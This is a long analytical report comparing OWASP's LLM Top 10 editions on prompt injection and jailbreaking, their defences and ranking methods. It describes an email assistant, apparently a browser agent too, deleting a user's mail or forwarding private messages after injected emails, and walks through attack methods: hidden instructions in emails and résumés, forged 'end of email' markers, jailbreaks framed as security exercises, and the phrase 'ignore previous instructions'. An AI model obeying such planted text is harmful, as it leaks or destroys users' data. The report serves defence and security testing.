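| A web page carries a jailbreak as one step of an attack | Indirect injection | Indirect injection and jailbreaking | Indirect injection and LLM Jailbreak | Both |

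Willison's scheme is the best at classifying attacks on a bare model, because there is no developer's prompt to override and the only defence that fails is the model's training. OWASP's 2023 definition is the worst, because its opening sentence covers these attacks but its account of direct injection requires a system prompt.

Many people would say the customer had "jailbroken" the shop chatbot, although a model's safety training doesn't forbid discounts. Whether this is a jailbreak under the 2025 edition or ATLAS depends on how broadly the reader interprets "safety protocols" or "guardrails".

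All four schemes classify the web page that leaks email as indirect prompt injection. The attack involves no forbidden content. The assistant forwards messages every day, and the only thing wrong with this request is that it came from the web page instead of the user.

Suppose a web page tells the assistant to write a fake password-reset notice and send it to everyone in the user's address book. The model's training would normally make it refuse, so the page presents the task as an approved security exercise. The injection gets the instruction to the model, the jailbreak overcomes the refusal, and the assistant uses its send function to email the notice. ATLAS suits this attack well because an analyst can record the two techniques separately and see which defence failed at each point. OWASP's 2025 scheme puts both techniques under LLM01, so a report that gives only that identifier doesn't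 distinguish them.

### Who has to act, and which tests count

Only someone who can change the bare model, usually the company that trained it, can make it refuse the napalm request more reliably. The shop is responsible for its own problem and can have ordinary code check every discount against a price list. The builder of the email assistant can stop it from sending mail while it reads a stranger's text. Both the company that trained the model and the company that built the application can defend against the password-reset attack, since better training might keep the model from writing the notice and a restricted send function would keep the application from sending it.

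Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* makes a similar distinction between the application's architecture and the model's safety training. It also attributes several breaches in 2025 to organisations defending against both attacks in the same way. Promptfoo sells tools for testing AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in that claim.

The division of labour isn't strict, because model developers also train against prompt injection. In October 2025, as Willison reported, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company had trained the agent in its new browser to ignore malicious instructions, but that prompt injection remained an unsolved problem. Application builders can benefit from that training, but they can also limit the damage from prompt injection without waiting for it.

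The tests differ more sharply. In a typical jailbreak test, the tester sends the model a list of harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. In a test for data theft, the tester gives the application an ordinary task, plants an instruction in a document or email it will read, and checks whether any private data leaks. If an assistant refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, we still know almost nothing about whether it would obey an email asking it to forward the latest sales figures, because that request isn't harmful in itself and a user might make it every week.

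Under the 2025 edition, however, jailbreaking is part of LLM01. A vendor can truthfully describe the 98% as a result for LLM01, and a customer may take it as evidence that the assistant protects email. Pillar Security notes that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" on product pages without specifying which attacks they mean. Willison gives the same warning about filters. A filter trained on known jailbreaks may catch a user who asks for a napalm recipe in the style of a late grandmother but let through the email about the sales figures.

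There is still a good argument for testing the two with the same methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks, which keep changing the input in response to what fails, to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Against Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data, fixed prompts succeeded 28% of the time and adaptive attacks 99%. Against Circuit Breaker, a defence against harmful output, the rates were 8% and 100%.

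These results support OWASP's view that the attacks have much in common, since similar search methods defeated defences against both. But a tester still has to choose what counts as success, such as a harmful answer or a stolen email. OWASP advises testers to treat the model as an untrusted user and check the application's trust boundaries and access controls, which counting refusals does not test.

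## What does OWASP tell developers to do, and does it say the problem can be fixed?

In every edition of its list, OWASP says it knows of no complete fix for prompt injection and recommends measures that make an attack less likely or less harmful. Its explanation for the lack of a complete fix and the measures it recommends have both changed since 2023. In 2026, it told developers to assume that an attack will eventually succeed.

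### How the admission changed

In version 1.1, from October 2023, OWASP wrote that "there is no fool-proof prevention within the LLM" because models do not separate instructions from outside data. In the 2025 edition, it wrote that "it is unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention", citing the randomness in how models work.

The 2023 statement rules out complete prevention inside the model but leaves open what a developer might achieve with ordinary code around it. The 2025 statement covers every method, inside or outside the model, but only expresses doubt that complete prevention is possible. A developer could take the change as good news, because a complete fix went from impossible to uncertain, or as bad news, because the doubt now extends to the surrounding code.

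The 2023 explanation is stronger. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and most applications then pick one of the likelier tokens at random. A developer can turn off this randomness so that the application always picks the most likely token. If the developer of the email assistant does this and the stranger's email still gets the assistant to forward the bank's message, the attack has become more reliable, because the same input will now produce the same result every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs.

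Randomness doesn't make a program vulnerable to injection either. An online shop might show each visitor a random product from its database, but if it uses parameterised queries, the fix for SQL injection, nobody can inject a command through its search box.

Randomness does affect testing. An email that fails 99 times may work on the hundredth attempt, so a developer learns little from one failed attack. This is a good reason to doubt any claim of a complete fix, but it doesn't explain why the attack exists.

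The 2023 explanation has a limit too. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would not follow commands in a stranger's email, but false information in the email could still affect its answer, because the model has to use the data to summarise anything. If the email falsely says that a supplier's bank details have changed, for example, the model may repeat the false details.

In 2025, OWASP also warned that neither RAG nor fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) fully mitigates prompt injection. RAG can make the problem worse, because attackers can hide instructions in any document it fetches.

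OWASP made its admission firmer again in 2026. According to HackerDNA, the prevention advice for LLM01 opens with the concession that no reliable prevention mechanism exists today. The word "today" limits this to the present and doesn't rule out a future fix. Respan reports that OWASP also found no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

ReversingLabs quotes Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, as saying that "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". That is a fair description of attempts to stop the model from following injected instructions, but developers can rule out some harms entirely by limiting what the model can do. An injection can't make an assistant send mail if the assistant has no way to send it.

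### From five measures to seven

OWASP recommended five measures in version 1.1 and seven in the 2025 edition. The table gives each measure's place in the two lists and its main effect. OWASP does not sort the measures by effect, so the effects listed are this report's interpretation of how each measure works.

| Measure | Place in 2023 | Place in 2025 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model the least access it needs | 1 | 4 | Limits harm |
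| Have a person approve risky actions | 2 | 5 | Limits harm |
| Separate and mark outside content | 3 | 6 | Makes injection less likely |
| Set trust boundaries around the model | 4 | Only as something to test, under 7 | Limits harm |
| Monitor input and output by hand | 5 | Dropped | Finds weaknesses |
| Constrain the model through its system prompt | None | 1 | Makes injection less likely |
| Define output formats and check them | None | 2 | Limits harm |
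| Filter input and output | None | 3 | Some of each |
| Test with simulated attacks | None | 7 | Finds weaknesses |

OWASP kept three measures in the same relative order: least privilege, human approval and marking outside content. It put three new measures ahead of them, which moved least privilege from first place to fourth. OWASP doesn't say that the measures are numbered by priority, but a developer with a week to spend will probably start at the top.

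The first recommendation on the 2025 list is to describe the model's role and limits in the system prompt and tell the model to ignore attempts to change its core instructions. This is easy to add and probably stops some crude attacks, but it depends on the model following the instruction, and the model is what the attacker is trying to fool. A similar warning failed to protect GPT-3 in 2022. Models have improved since then, but no code enforces the instruction.

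The advice also conflicts with OWASP's longstanding position, as Respan describes it, that a system prompt should never serve as a security control. A developer can follow both by writing careful instructions and then designing the rest of the application as if those instructions weren't there. But a developer wouldn't infer that from the order of the 2025 list.

OWASP's 2023 entry on trust boundaries warned that a compromised model might "hide or manipulate information prior to presenting it to the user". It also advised developers to highlight potentially untrustworthy answers on the screen. Developers could still use both points, but neither appears in the 2025 measures, which mention trust boundaries only as something for testers to probe.

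Dropping manual monitoring from the list was easier to justify, since OWASP had already conceded that it was "not a mitigation". A person who reads a sample of last month's conversations may discover an attack, but too late to stop it. The new measure, adversarial testing, has the same weakness. It reveals problems that somebody then has to fix, yet OWASP lists it among measures that mitigate an injection's impact.

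#### Who should hold the API token

OWASP also changed its advice on API tokens, the secret strings a program sends to a service to prove it has permission to use that service. In 2023, OWASP advised developers to "provide the LLM with its own API tokens" for plugins and data access. In 2025, it told them to give the tokens to the application and handle those functions in code.

The 2023 advice was sensible because an email assistant that has its own account with limited permissions doesn't need the user's password, and the company can revoke its access separately. But a developer who took the wording literally might put the token in the model's input. An injected instruction could then get the model to reveal the token, and the attacker could use it from another computer long after the conversation ended.

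Under the 2025 advice, the model never receives the token. It produces a request containing, for example, a recipient and a message, and the application checks whether the request is acceptable. If it is, the application attaches the token and contacts the mail service.

This prevents theft of the token but not misuse of it. If the application executes every request the model makes, the stranger can still have the bank's message forwarded without learning the token. Checks in the application's code protect against that misuse. According to Respan, the 2026 entry on excessive agency goes further and recommends passing privileged calls through a "deterministic policy engine", fixed code that checks the purpose and details of each call just before running it.

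### The seven measures applied to the email assistant

Suppose the email assistant's developer adopts all seven measures from the 2025 edition. The stranger again sends an email with instructions for the assistant to forward the latest message from the bank and leave the stranger's email out of the summary.

**Constraining the model.** The developer adds a rule to the system prompt telling the assistant to summarise instructions found in emails and never follow them. This may be enough if the stranger just writes "ignore your instructions". A more skilled attacker might imitate the style of the model's private reasoning, which Ye and colleagues found that models tend to mistake for their own. The developer can't forbid forwarding altogether, because users want that feature. The rule makes an injection less likely but does nothing once one has succeeded.

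**Checking output formats.** When the user asks for a summary, the application accepts only a list with one entry per message, each with a sender, a subject and a sentence of text. A call to the send-mail function fails this check, so the bank's message stays where it is. The application can also compare the number of entries with the number of messages to detect a missing entry. Ordinary code makes both checks, so the stranger's instructions can't turn them off.

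The check is weaker when the user's request involves sending mail. If the user asks the assistant to forward the bank's message to an accountant, a call containing the stranger's address still has the correct format. False statements in the summary also pass if they are in the right place. OWASP also suggests asking the model for detailed reasoning and citations. Code can confirm that a cited email exists, but not that the model described it accurately. These measures limit the harm from an injection but do not prevent the injection itself.

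An input filter examines the stranger's email before the assistant reads it. The filter checks the text regardless of colour, so white letters on a white background aren't hidden from it. A polite request to forward a message is harder to catch because it looks like ordinary office mail.

Many filters, often called guardrails, are themselves language models. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) argues that both small and large models have drawbacks as filters. Developers choose a small, fast model because every message has to wait for the filter, but an attacker can then hide an instruction in a puzzle that the small model can't solve and the main model can. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more, but it would make every request slower and more expensive, and an attacker might fool it in the same way. Red Hat compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which block known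 attacks on a website but don't fix its flaws.

Filters can also examine what the assistant produces. OWASP recommends the "RAG Triad", which checks whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question, whether that text supports the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question. The stranger's email could pass all three checks. It is relevant to a request for the morning's mail, and a summary that leaves it out can still be accurate about everything else. The theft happens in a function call, which the checks don't cover. A simpler filter that searches outgoing mail for account numbers might work better, but it would also block the message to the accountant, and an attacker could ask the model to spell out the digits.

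Under **least privilege**, if this assistant only needs to summarise, the developer can give it permission to read mail and nothing else. The injection may still fool the model, but the model has no send function to use. Respan illustrates the 2026 entry on excessive agency with almost the same example, in which an extension that only needs to read a mailbox can also send from it.

If an assistant has to send mail, the developer can limit which addresses it can send to. The system prompt in the original example told the model never to write to addresses outside the company. If the developer moves that rule into the code that sends mail, the code will reject the stranger's address however persuasive the email was. But an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account could still receive the bank's message, and the user could no longer forward it to an outside accountant. The assistant can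 also leak data without a send function if the application loads images from addresses that the model writes, so the developer has to restrict image loading too.

**Human approval.** Before sending anything, the application shows the user the recipient and the text and asks for confirmation. A user who only wanted a summary will probably notice that something is wrong, but one who has already approved forty messages that day may confirm without looking. The 2023 warning about a compromised model also applies, because the model might describe the action as "archive newsletter", so the application should build the confirmation from the function call itself. Approval does not protect against a misleading summary, since there is no action to approve.

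**Marking outside content.** The application puts every email between markers that identify it as untrusted. In 2023, OWASP named ChatML, an OpenAI format that labels the source of each part of the input, as a way to do this. The developer also has to remove any copies of the markers from the emails, or the stranger can write a false "end of email" and follow it with text that appears to come from the developer. Even then, the markers only give the model better information about the source. Spotlighting is a defence of this type, and adaptive attacks almost always defeated it.

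In adversarial testing, testers send the assistant hundreds of hostile emails and check whether anything leaves the mailbox. OWASP's advice to treat the model as an untrusted user suggests a better test, in which testers submit the forbidden function call themselves, as if they had already taken control of the model. If the application blocks a call to send the bank's message to a stranger, it will block that call regardless of which email prompted it or how the model's output varies between runs. Neither test would reveal much about misleading summaries, which don't require a forbidden call.

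For this assistant, the second, fourth and fifth measures in OWASP's 2025 list best protect the bank's message from theft, because they don't depend on the model detecting the attack. None of the seven measures reliably prevents a false summary.

OWASP's separate *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives developers more practical help, including sample code for several of these measures. One sample is a filter that searches for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" and misspelled versions of them. The code is a reasonable starting point, but the filter alone is one of the weakest protections on the list.

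### The 2026 advice is to assume the model will be fooled

Invicti quotes the project's leaders as telling developers in the 2026 edition to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and advising them instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when an attack succeeds. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP takes the same position in its advice on prompt injection. Developers should expect an attacker to get past the model's instruction boundary eventually, so they should restrict what the model may do and where its output may go.

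Steve Wilson, who founded the list, made a similar point in OWASP's announcement, calling for "enforceable controls" around what AI systems can access, decide and do. An instruction in a system prompt isn't an enforceable control, although the previous edition listed such instructions first among its measures.

Mend.io presents this as a change in the job, after the industry had spent two years working on improving the model. That is true of the emphasis in the 2025 edition, but OWASP had already put least privilege first in 2023 and told developers to treat the model as an untrusted user. The 2026 position is largely a return to that advice, stated more forcefully and for applications that can do more damage.

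For prompt injection (LLM01), Superblocks, which sells a platform for building internal business software, lists input segmentation, least-privilege access to tools, and human approval of consequential actions. OWASP kept the same three measures from 2023 to 2025. The 2026 edition also has tiered measures, so a team can start with basic protections and add more demanding ones later. Infosecurity Magazine describes the tiers in connection with sensitive information disclosure, the second entry. For prompt injection, Respan describes layered defences, with several used at once because each will sometimes fail.

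A small company can use tiers to decide what to build first. Layering defences helps only if they fail in different ways. Two filters based on similar models may both miss the same email, but a filter and a restricted send function probably won't fail together.

Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* summarises the advice for the whole list in four steps, one of which is to check access rights before retrieving documents. In a support chatbot, the search would then return only the current customer's records, so an injection can't reveal anybody else's. This check would not protect the email assistant's user, who is allowed to read the bank's message, because the problem there is where the message goes next.

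#### Looking for dangerous combinations

According to HackerDNA, OWASP also recommends checking an application before launch for what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An application is in danger if it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities closes the main route for stealing data.

The email assistant has all three. Without access to private data, it would have nothing useful to read. The developer could instead let it process only messages from colleagues, or stop it from sending anything outside the company. Either restriction would block the stranger's original attack but disappoint some users.

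The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it can miss other harms. An assistant that can't communicate with outsiders might still delete the whole inbox because it followed an instruction in an email. Red Hat describes a broader version by Tim Kellogg, who gives a colour to each of three risks: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or send data out. No agent or tool may have all three colours, so the rule would prohibit an assistant that could delete the inbox this way. Red Hat warns that the labels have to stay accurate, because attackers can manipulate a source that used to be trustworthy.

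Either check takes an afternoon and requires no special tools, so it is a good first step for a small team. Mend.io points out that in large companies, few security teams have a complete list of the AI components in use and what each can access. Mend.io sells software that makes such lists, but its point is sound, because a team can't restrict an assistant it doesn't know about.

#### Where containment helps less

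The 2026 advice works best when the harm comes from an action that code can block, and less well when it comes from the model's answer itself. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a résumé. The recruiter's model passes every check above because it has no tools, no private data and no way to contact anyone, but it still recommends the wrong candidate.

In that case, the only way to contain the damage is to make less depend on the model's answer. The recruiter could read the résumés of everyone on the shortlist, which would probably expose this applicant. But that wouldn't help a good candidate whom the model ranked too low to make the shortlist because of instructions in a rival's résumé, and reading every résumé would remove the reason for using the model. In such cases, making the model more resistant to injected instructions is still worthwhile, even though OWASP's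 advice gives that lower priority.

### How well the defences work

Developers have made models more resistant to prompt injection, but the published results fall well short of a guarantee. Red Hat reviews two methods that train models to weight text according to its type. Instructional Segment Embedding labels text inside the model as system instructions, user instructions, data or output. Red Hat reports a modest improvement of 15–18% over the baseline. The instruction hierarchy trains a model to detect when lower-ranking text would override higher-ranking text. Its improvements range from 10% to 63%, depending on the benchmark.

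In Red Hat's account, models trained on the instruction hierarchy succeeded about 95% of the time on the best test and 72% on some others. Even a 5% failure rate matters because a stranger can send more than one email. If each email had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of *n* emails works would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at 14 emails and reaches about 64% at 20. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one version of an email may resist similar versions too. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who keeps guessing.

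Anthropic has published attack success rates for a product much like the email assistant. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) describes tests of a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude click, type and read pages for the user. Across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case before the safeguards, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking.

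In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in browser tests against an attacker that adapted its attempts, and said this was still a meaningful risk. The two sets of figures come from different tests, so they don't measure the exact size of the improvement, and in both cases Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, they suggest that training and safeguards can make a large difference, and a company would be foolish to give them up just because the protection is incomplete.

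Adaptive attackers succeed much more often than fixed lists of attacks, so a buyer should ask how many attacks succeeded, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the attacker could change its approach.

Red Hat also objects to relying on training because the company that trains the model decides how much authority each kind of text should have, although the application's developer knows more about where the text comes from. A bug report from a colleague might deserve some trust in one application and none in another. Red Hat prefers ASIDE, the design that rotates the embeddings of data, because it at least lets the application mark which text is data.

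### Guarantees from outside the model

Some researchers now design applications in which a model can't take certain actions even if an injection succeeds. Red Hat describes one approach, Type-Directed Privilege Separation, which divides the work between agents. An agent without privileges reads the untrusted text and can pass on only approved types of data, such as a date or a number. A privileged agent acts on that data and never sees the original text. An attacker could still supply a false date, but couldn't pass instructions through a field that accepts only dates.

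Red Hat reports that this greatly reduces successful injections in benchmarks and eliminates some indirect attacks. But developers have to design the data types for each application, and the privileged agent may do its job worse because it loses useful context along with the attacker's text.

CaMeL takes a more general approach. Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the user asks the assistant to forward the latest message from the bank to an accountant:

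1. A privileged model reads the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds the message, looks up the accountant's address and sends the message there.
2. If the program needs information from the text of an email, it passes the text to a second model that has no access to tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.
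4. Before each action, the software checks those records against the developer's security policies. If the recipient's address came from a stranger's email, it can block the message or ask the user.

The stranger's email can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the email. The email may completely mislead the second model, but that model has no send function. The protection comes from the software and its policies, so it doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack.

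According to the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents. An undefended system completed 84%. Losing seven percentage points is a fairly small sacrifice for an assistant that handles bank messages, although somebody also has to write the policies and keep them correct.

CaMeL is the best reply to the claim that nothing can be done about prompt injection. It is consistent with OWASP's 2023 position, which denied only that prevention was possible "within the LLM". CaMeL's guarantee covers only actions and the movement of data, so the second model can still produce a false summary of an email, and the user may believe it.

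The design also works poorly when the content of an email has to determine what happens next. For example, a user might tell the assistant to do whatever their manager asks in the latest email, which means treating that email as instructions. The privileged model can't plan those steps without reading the email, and once it does, an attacker who can write as the manager can give it instructions too.

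## Why does OWASP rank prompt injection first when recorded incidents do not?

OWASP ranks prompt injection first mainly because practitioners vote it first, and their vote carries about three-quarters of the weight in the 2026 edition. Recorded incidents carry the other quarter, and prompt injection would have missed the top ten on those alone. OWASP says companies defend against prompt injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. This is probably true of some companies, but the count would also be low if people filed injections under other names, failed to report them, or overestimated the risk.

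### How OWASP makes the list

Steve Wilson, who founded the list in 2023, has said that his first draft was largely machine-generated. The group that took up the project reported nearly 500 experts, of whom over 125, about a quarter, were active contributors. Members proposed 43 threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting.

The machine-generated draft may have influenced members, since people often start from the list in front of them, but they could propose other threats and vote the draft's ideas out. They also had few incidents to go on. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the group made its first list. That is a slight exaggeration, because Greshake and colleagues had already attacked Bing Chat, though only as a research demonstration.

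According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), every edition before 2026, including the 2025 one, was based on hundreds of practitioners voting on which risks matter most. A risk can matter because it happens often, because it does great damage, or because nobody knows how to fix it. The last reason applies strongly to prompt injection even if it is rare, so voters may have ranked it first without thinking it is common.

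### What the incident data added

For the 2026 edition, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and found that 1,075 of the records, about 14%, had too little detail to sort, which left 6,639. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

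The project's leads kept the vote at 75% of the weight because, as Help Net Security quotes them, "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. They say the remaining quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when belief and evidence are far apart.

Some caution was sensible, since OWASP was using the data for the first time and the classifiers must have made mistakes. But "noisy" is the wrong word for the problem with prompt injection, because chance can't plausibly push a leading cause of incidents out of the top ten in a sample of 6,639. If 10% of all such incidents were really prompt injections, a random sample of that size would contain about 664, and chance would rarely change that number by more than 50. A bias in how the databases collect or label incidents could push prompt injection out of the top ten, and another year of records from the same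 databases would have the same bias.

### Which risks moved

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | None |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | None |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | Up 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | Down 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | Down 1 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | Up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Up 2 |
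| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 | Down 1 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Down 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | Down 5 |

Unbounded Consumption, which covers attacks and faults that run up an application's computing costs, rose the most, from tenth to sixth. An Invicti article reports this rise but calls Excessive Agency's the biggest. The mistake is easy to make because Excessive Agency reached the top three and got most of the attention. Improper Output Handling moved furthest in either direction, falling five places.

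The incident data explain less of this movement than their publicity might suggest. According to Help Net Security, Unbounded Consumption rose because practitioners now worry more about cost, and Excessive Agency rose because both the vote and the incident data supported the change. Only Misinformation rose against the vote. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data, so it moved up two places.

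The four risks that fell by one place kept their order and fell only because others passed them. Improper Output Handling's fall is harder to interpret. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says it dropped because everything above it became more urgent, and calls this "a relative move on a crowded list". He may be right, but we can't tell from the ranking, because output handling would also have fallen if it had become safer while the other risks stayed the same. OWASP also widened this entry, the last on the list, to cover programs that automatically fetch images or links from a model's output, which is one of the standard ways to steal data after an injection.

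Not everyone accepts excessive agency's new third place. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that a system can repair its own security flaws only if it has enough freedom to act. But his argument is about the remedy, and even if he is right, excessive agency could still be doing a great deal of harm today.

### How the vote could outweigh the incidents

Help Net Security, ReversingLabs and Invicti report the two weights, but none gives the formula that combines the vote with the incidents. The formula matters because the most obvious one would probably not put prompt injection first.

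As an illustration, and not as a description of OWASP's method, suppose the project simply averaged each risk's two ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote. It fell outside the top ten by incidents, so its best possible rank there was eleventh. (This also means that OWASP must have sorted incidents into more than ten categories.) Its score would be

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

A risk that came second on both measures would score 2.0 and rank first overall, because lower scores rank higher. If incidents had weight *w*, prompt injection would score 1 + 10*w*, which is below 2.0 only if *w* is less than 10%.

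Sensitive Information Disclosure may well have been that risk. It finished second, and Invicti describes it as the one entry where the vote and the incidents fully agree. If it placed second on both measures, or third on both, it would have ranked above prompt injection under this formula, so OWASP probably used another rule.

OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks, which would let a large lead in the vote count for more. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that prompt injection scored 95 out of 100 in the vote and 5 on incidents, while disclosure scored 70 and 60. With the vote weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%, prompt injection would finish ahead, 72.5 to 67.5. Under those weights, a risk stays ahead if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on incidents.

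Another possibility is that the leads made an exception for prompt injection. Invicti says the entry keeps first place despite the incident data mainly because of the strength of companies' defences. ReversingLabs instead reports that the balance between the two weights determines every final rank. If the leads raised prompt injection's rank because of OWASP's argument about defences, the rank is only as sound as that argument, whereas the argument is just a comment on the result if the arithmetic alone kept the entry first.

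### Does strong defence explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the difference between its ranking and the incident records to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it says that teams "fight injection hard", so successful attacks seldom appear in public records, which therefore understate the danger.

The reasoning is valid in principle. Measles is rare where nearly everyone is vaccinated, and that is no reason to stop vaccinating. But we know the vaccine is responsible because we can compare cases before and after its introduction, and among people with and without it. For prompt injection, we would need to compare successful attacks before and after companies built defences, or at companies with and without them. The accounts of OWASP's data by Help Net Security, Infosecurity Magazine and Invicti include neither comparison.

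The explanation also requires defences that work. Patel takes the low count as a sign that they do, and DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) credits the filters that companies put in front of their models. But Wilson, in the same ReversingLabs article as Patel, says that prompt injection is now considered unavoidable and that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Tests by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues fit Wilson's view better, since adaptive attacks got past most of the published defences they tested.

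These claims are compatible if companies mostly limit the damage instead of stopping the injection. An injected assistant that can't send mail produces no stolen email and probably no incident report. Some companies surely do this well, but OWASP moved Excessive Agency up to third place because many applications have too much power, and the incidents match the vote on that point. With so many incidents coming from models with too few restrictions, it is hard to argue that companies restrict their models well enough to hide most injections.

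Companies also spend money on preventing leaks of sensitive information, yet the incident count for leaks matches practitioners' expectations. For defences to explain why prompt injection has fewer recorded incidents than practitioners expect, they would have to lower its count without similarly lowering the count for leaks. That could happen, because many leaks are accidental and defences against attackers won't catch those, but OWASP would need to show it.

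Another difficulty is that vulnerability databases contain flaws as well as attacks. A researcher can still find and report a flaw that a company's filter may stop criminals from exploiting. If more people work on prompt injection, they may report more flaws, which would raise the count.

The defence effect is therefore a reasonable explanation for what happens at the "mature teams" OWASP mentions, but it is much less convincing as the main reason prompt injection disappears from the top ten.

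### Other explanations

**People may record an injection under its consequence.** In a diagram in the 2026 edition, OWASP arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring contains ways into a system: prompt injection, supply chain, and data and model poisoning. The middle ring contains risks that amplify an attack, such as excessive agency. The centre contains the final impacts: sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

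When the stranger's email made an assistant forward a message from the user's bank, the injection was the entry point, the unsupervised send function amplified it, and the disclosure of the message was the impact. The person who reports the incident may know only that a private message reached an outsider. A classifier that gives each incident a single category will probably choose disclosure, so the count for prompt injection could be zero even after a thousand such incidents.

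OWASP's own 2025 entry on prompt injection labelled the email assistant flaw CVE-2024-5184 "code injection". A classifier that relied on such labels could easily put the record in the wrong category.

This is probably the best of the rival explanations, because it follows from OWASP's own descriptions of the risks. It would be weaker if the classifiers could assign several categories to one incident. It also raises a doubt about the whole ranking, since anyone using a list that ranks causes against their own consequences will have to count some incidents arbitrarily.

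**Victims may not report injections.** Under-reporting affects every risk on the list, so it can explain the low rank only if people report injections less often than other problems. That may well be the case, because injections can be harder to notice. In Invicti's example of misinformation, a developer's assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it. That engineer knows what went wrong, but the user whose assistant forwarded the bank's message saw an ordinary summary and may never find out.

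**Vulnerability databases may be poorly suited to recording prompt injection.** They work best when a flaw affects particular versions of a product and the maker can release a fix. Prompt injection affects nearly every application that gives untrusted text to a language model, and a maker can usually block only one attack route at a time. A researcher who gets a company's chatbot to ignore its system prompt may have no product version to name and no fix to wait for. Email assistants can receive CVE numbers, as the example above shows, so the problem is at most partial.

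**Practitioners may overestimate the risk.** The voters chose to work on language model security, and prompt injection is the field's most famous attack. Many of them also work for companies that sell defences. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, points out that Wilson is both a leader of the project and chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. Constantin advises reading Wilson's arguments with both roles in mind. Mend.io argues that practitioners expect harm to come from attackers, while the most expensive recorded failures involved a model that was wrong. Mend.io also has products to sell, but its argument fits the gap between the vote and the recorded incidents for Misinformation.

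Prompt injection works in laboratory tests, such as Anthropic's on its browser assistant, so its lower rank in recorded incidents doesn't mean the attack fails. Attackers may still rarely use it, especially if they can steal the same data more easily with a fake login page. The voters may also be considering future harm. Companies are giving models more tools and permissions each year, so an injection could do more harm in 2027 than one recorded in 2025, and a count of past incidents wouldn't reflect that.

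### What data would settle the question

Several of these explanations could be true together. The table lists findings that would support each of them.

| Explanation | Findings that would support it |
|---|---|
| Strong defences hide the risk | Security logs contain many blocked attempts, and successful attacks are much more common at similar companies with weaker defences |
| People file injections under their consequences | Reviewers reread incidents filed as disclosure or excessive agency and find that many began with an injection |
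| Victims under-report | Confidential investigations find many unpublished injections, and a larger unpublished share than for other risks |
| Vulnerability databases suit injection poorly | Databases reject or relabel researchers' reports of injection more often than reports of other flaws |
| Practitioners overestimate the risk | Careful monitoring finds few attempts and few successes, even at companies with weak defences |

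OWASP could test the filing explanation with incidents it already has. It could draw 300 at random from those its classifiers assigned to disclosure and excessive agency, and have two people record the way in, the amplifier and the impact for each. If 20% began with an injection, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, precise enough to show whether the original count was badly wrong. Some reports won't describe how the incident began, and the reviewers would have to count those separately.

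The incident ranks for supply chain and poisoning would also help explain the gap, because OWASP places both in the same outer ring as prompt injection. If all three rank far lower by incidents than in the vote, the records probably list consequences more often than causes. If only prompt injection does, the reason must be more specific to it.

Under-reporting is harder to measure, but a new European law may help. Since 11 September 2026, as Constantin reports, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Penalties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. These reports could reveal attacks that would otherwise stay private, if the authorities publish figures by type of attack. But the law covers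 products, not how a company deploys an agent. If a company gives a well-built email assistant access to far more data than it needs, and a stranger's message then gets the assistant to empty the mailbox, the manufacturer may have nothing to report.

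## Why does OWASP call the same attack goal hijacking when it hits an agent?

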